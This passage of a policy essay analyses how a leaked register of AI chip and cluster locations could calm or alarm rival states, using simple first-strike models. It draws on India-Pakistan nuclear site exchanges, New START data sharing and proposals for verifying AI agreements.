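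Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives rough probabilities for a similar chain of premises, with China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence at about 70%. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then another 60% that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war:

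0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one analyst's judgements, but they help show where a register would matter. If China learned where American chips were, its expectations about superintelligence would hardly change, and neither would American willingness to risk war. If the register raised the middle figure, the chance of successful sabotage, from 60% to 70%, the result would be only 29%.

### How the same leak could calm or alarm a rival

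A state has a first-strike incentive if waiting looks worse than attacking. Let q be the probability that the rival will gain a decisive lead if nobody stops it, and s the probability that an attack would prevent this. Let c be the cost of the resulting war, as a share of the cost of being dominated. A state that waits has an expected loss of q. A state that attacks has an expected loss of c + q(1 − s). Attacking looks better when:

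q > c + q(1 − s), which simplifies to q × s > c

The numbers below are invented, with c set at 0.3:

| What the stolen register shows | q | s | q × s | Does attacking look better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| The rival has less capacity than feared | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | No |
| The rival is about to take a decisive lead | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Yes |
| All the important clusters are at a few known sites | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Yes |
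| Less capacity than feared, all at a few known sites | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | No |

In the optimistic view, a leak replaces worst-case guesses with facts, as satellite photographs did during the missile gap. It might also make a threat of sabotage more believable, so that the rival slows down and nobody has to attack.

The argument about worst-case guesses assumes that governments exaggerate when they lack information. If their estimates are already sensible, good information can't reduce their fears on average, because it will raise q in some cases and lower it in others. Suppose a state puts q at 0.4 because it considers 0.1 and 0.7 equally likely, and a stolen register reveals which is right. With s at 0.5, the state would not have attacked before the theft, but there is a 50% chance that it will attack afterward.

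Another state might think q is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.0, and so put it at 0.7. It would attack without the register, but with the register there is a 50% chance that it would hold back. A leak is therefore more likely to prevent a war if the thief was already close to attacking, and more likely to cause one if the thief was willing to wait.

Mazarr writes that neither Washington nor Beijing currently seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat in AI. If he is right, both are willing to wait, and a leak is more likely to alarm them than to calm them, although a list of chips may not much alarm a government that doubts superintelligence is possible. In a crisis, if one side were close to attacking, a leak would have a better chance of holding it back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the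 Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

### Striking first, hiding and spreading out

A register could also make a disarming attack look feasible by showing that most of a rival's capacity is at a few sites. Arnold describes how fear of such an attack could reinforce itself. Each government thinks its rival will attack on coming to believe that the government is close to superintelligence, so each thinks it had better attack first.

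In a nuclear crisis, a first strike can destroy the weapons that would otherwise strike back. An attack on data centres leaves the victim's missiles and most of its other forces intact, so the attacker gains less by going first. The incentive to go first could be stronger if the victim came to depend on AI in those data centres for its defences. Mazarr also points out that a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack, which gives its rival a reason to act early, on weaker evidence.

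An owner that discovers a theft may start hiding its clusters or dividing them among more sites. Specialists disagree about whether this would make war more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's projects to stay visible and open to disruption, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting a project in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead wants the United States to conceal, disperse and strengthen its AI infrastructure, because he thinks the nuclear peace of the Cold War rested on forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends that the United States deter AI-related conflict by making its AI industry more resilient.

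If Mazarr is right, a leak that frightens the owner into dispersing its clusters could eventually make both countries safer. But building new sites takes years, and during that time a thief that still had access to the register could watch the clusters spread out with each update and conclude that it had to attack soon or lose the chance.

### Whether one side or both can see

An undiscovered theft changes only the thief's behaviour. If the owner discovers the theft but has no comparable information about the thief, it knows that it is exposed but must still guess at its rival's strength, which is probably the most dangerous situation. If both sides have stolen each other's registers, both may have better estimates of the other's strength, but neither can be sure what the other has seen or whether it trusts the stolen data.

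A leak is most likely to calm both sides if each can see the other's main clusters and knows that the other can see its own. Open sources already reveal most of the largest American clusters but fewer of the Chinese ones, so an American theft of Chinese records would bring the two countries closer to seeing each other equally well, while a Chinese theft of American records would widen a gap that already favours China, at least on location. American intelligence may have secretly closed some of this gap, but that cannot reassure China if China doesn't know about it.

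### What India and Pakistan tell each other

Some rivals deliberately tell each other where their sensitive sites are. India and Pakistan have done this every year since 1992, even though they fought in 1999 and 2025. In the 1980s, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, Pakistan feared that India would attack its nuclear plants. The two governments signed the agreement behind these exchanges on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991.

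Every 1 January, India and Pakistan give each other the latitude and longitude of their nuclear installations. Their agreement covers a broad range of installations, including power stations, research reactors and uranium enrichment plants. In return, each country promises not to attack the other's installations or help anyone else do so. Diplomats hand over the lists at the same time in New Delhi and Islamabad, and neither government publishes them.

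The agreement provides for no inspections, so each country can check the other's list only against its own intelligence. After the first exchange, each reportedly believed that the other had left out an enrichment plant, but they kept exchanging lists. Each country has a reason to list all its sites, because an attack on an undeclared site is easier to excuse.

Nobody can prove that the lists have prevented an attack. Both countries have nuclear weapons and would have had good reasons not to attack each other's reactors even without an agreement. Still, three decades of exchanges show that rivals can share the addresses of these sites without making attacks on them more common.

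A list of AI clusters could come with the same promise. This would fit Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The promise would conflict with MAIM, which depends on each side remaining free to attack them. Under MAIM, the same list would help the other side choose its targets.

### What the United States and Russia told each other

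The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow involved far more data. Under New START, in force from 2011, each country could deploy no more than 1,550 nuclear warheads and 700 long-range missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged the numbers, types and locations of the weapons the treaty covered. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, much as each chip would in a chip register. Each country had to notify the other when it moved or scrapped a missile or bomber.

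Both countries could check these declarations. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and on some visits the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A state that steals a register gains no right to visit a site or to ask why two numbers don't match.

Each side could safely disclose where its missile silos were because the treaty let it keep the locations of its submarines on patrol secret. Even a perfect attack on the silos would have left enough warheads for a devastating reply. Countries have no hidden reserve of large AI clusters comparable to those submarines. A country that listed all its large clusters would show its rival everything it relied on for frontier training, although its military could still retaliate.

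Notice of a training run would resemble the notice that a 1988 agreement requires for missile launches. Each country must give at least 24 hours' warning before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, with the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. The warning makes the other side less likely to mistake a test for an attack. Satellites can detect a launch within minutes, so each side can quickly tell whether the other is keeping the agreement. A country that received notice of a training run could not check it as easily.

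Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, though it said it would keep giving notice of launches. The treaty expired in February 2026. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, fears that the nuclear arms control that helped end the Cold War may be beyond repair. He blames new technologies, rivalries among more than two states, and domestic politics that punish compromise. The United States still knows where Russia's silos were when the data exchanges stopped, and most of them will still be there. Likewise, a country that shared the addresses of its data centres could not take them back if an agreement collapsed.

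### Proposals to share data on AI chips

Any agreement to share chip data faces a problem that Coe and Vaynman described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is keeping its promises, but the same information can make the rival less secure. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a ban on keeping a certain weapon at military bases. Verifying the ban would require each state to reveal where its bases are, and the other could later attack them.

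Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to AI with a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A joint office would receive records of chip use from developers, cloud providers and cluster operators, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The chip register would be a check on the declarations, since a large run needs chips that appear somewhere in the inventory.

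Daley compares these choices to the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept in order to limit spying by inspectors. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement could end the same way, covering the largest clusters but leaving out smaller ones and military sites.

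Under MIRI's draft treaty, states would share much more. Members would have to declare their AI chips and keep all but the smallest clusters at monitored sites. The treaty would also let them act against a state that was developing superintelligence despite the treaty. Members would therefore disclose their sites and promise to obey strict limits, which India and Pakistan do not promise, but they would have no guarantee that those sites would always be safe.

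Aarne and Petrie distinguish two assurances that states might want. The first is that AI will not upset the balance of power among the major states, and a shared register would help with this. The second is that a particular state will not use AI to threaten others' sovereignty, for example by making their nuclear deterrents useless. A state could break this second assurance while keeping to its declared number of chips, because the assurance concerns what the AI does.

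The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organization, raises a similar objection. It argues that counting and capping suit weapons but not AI, a general-purpose technology whose development depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. The objection is strong against the idea that a chip count can measure military power, but weaker against Daley's agreement, which requires only warning of large runs and sets no limit on AI development as a whole.

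Cryptography could reduce how much each side has to reveal. For every entry in its chip register, a state would add a secret random number and use a mathematical function to turn the result into a code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the entry. The state gives its rival all the codes, inspectors choose some at random, and the state reveals only those entries. By recalculating the codes, the inspectors can confirm that nobody has changed the entries since, and they can then visit the sites. If 5% of the entries are false, the chance that a check of 50 finds at least one is:

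1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The rival would see 50 entries in a register that might contain a million. Such sampling works well for chips but badly for large clusters, because a country has so few that inspectors would soon see them all. Sampling also cannot reveal chips that the state never listed, so both sides would still need satellites, customs records and spies.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds several similarities between nuclear and AI agreements, including the need to check national inventories of items with both civilian and military uses. But it predicts that governments will accept only less costly and less intrusive checks for AI, at least until they take the risks more seriously. The leading country may have another reason to refuse. Daley points out that early warning helps the country that is behind, so a leader that expects a lasting monopoly would give up part of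 its advantage by accepting checks.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could persuade the leader to accept inspections, because they would be better than constant attacks on its projects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leader could instead act to convince its rivals that it would not use its AI to dominate them. The leader might not have to reveal everything, since rivals could decide against war once they were somewhat more confident of their safety. If a stolen register showed that the largest clusters were serving ordinary customers, a rival might believe it more readily than an official declaration, because nobody had written the register for the rival to read.
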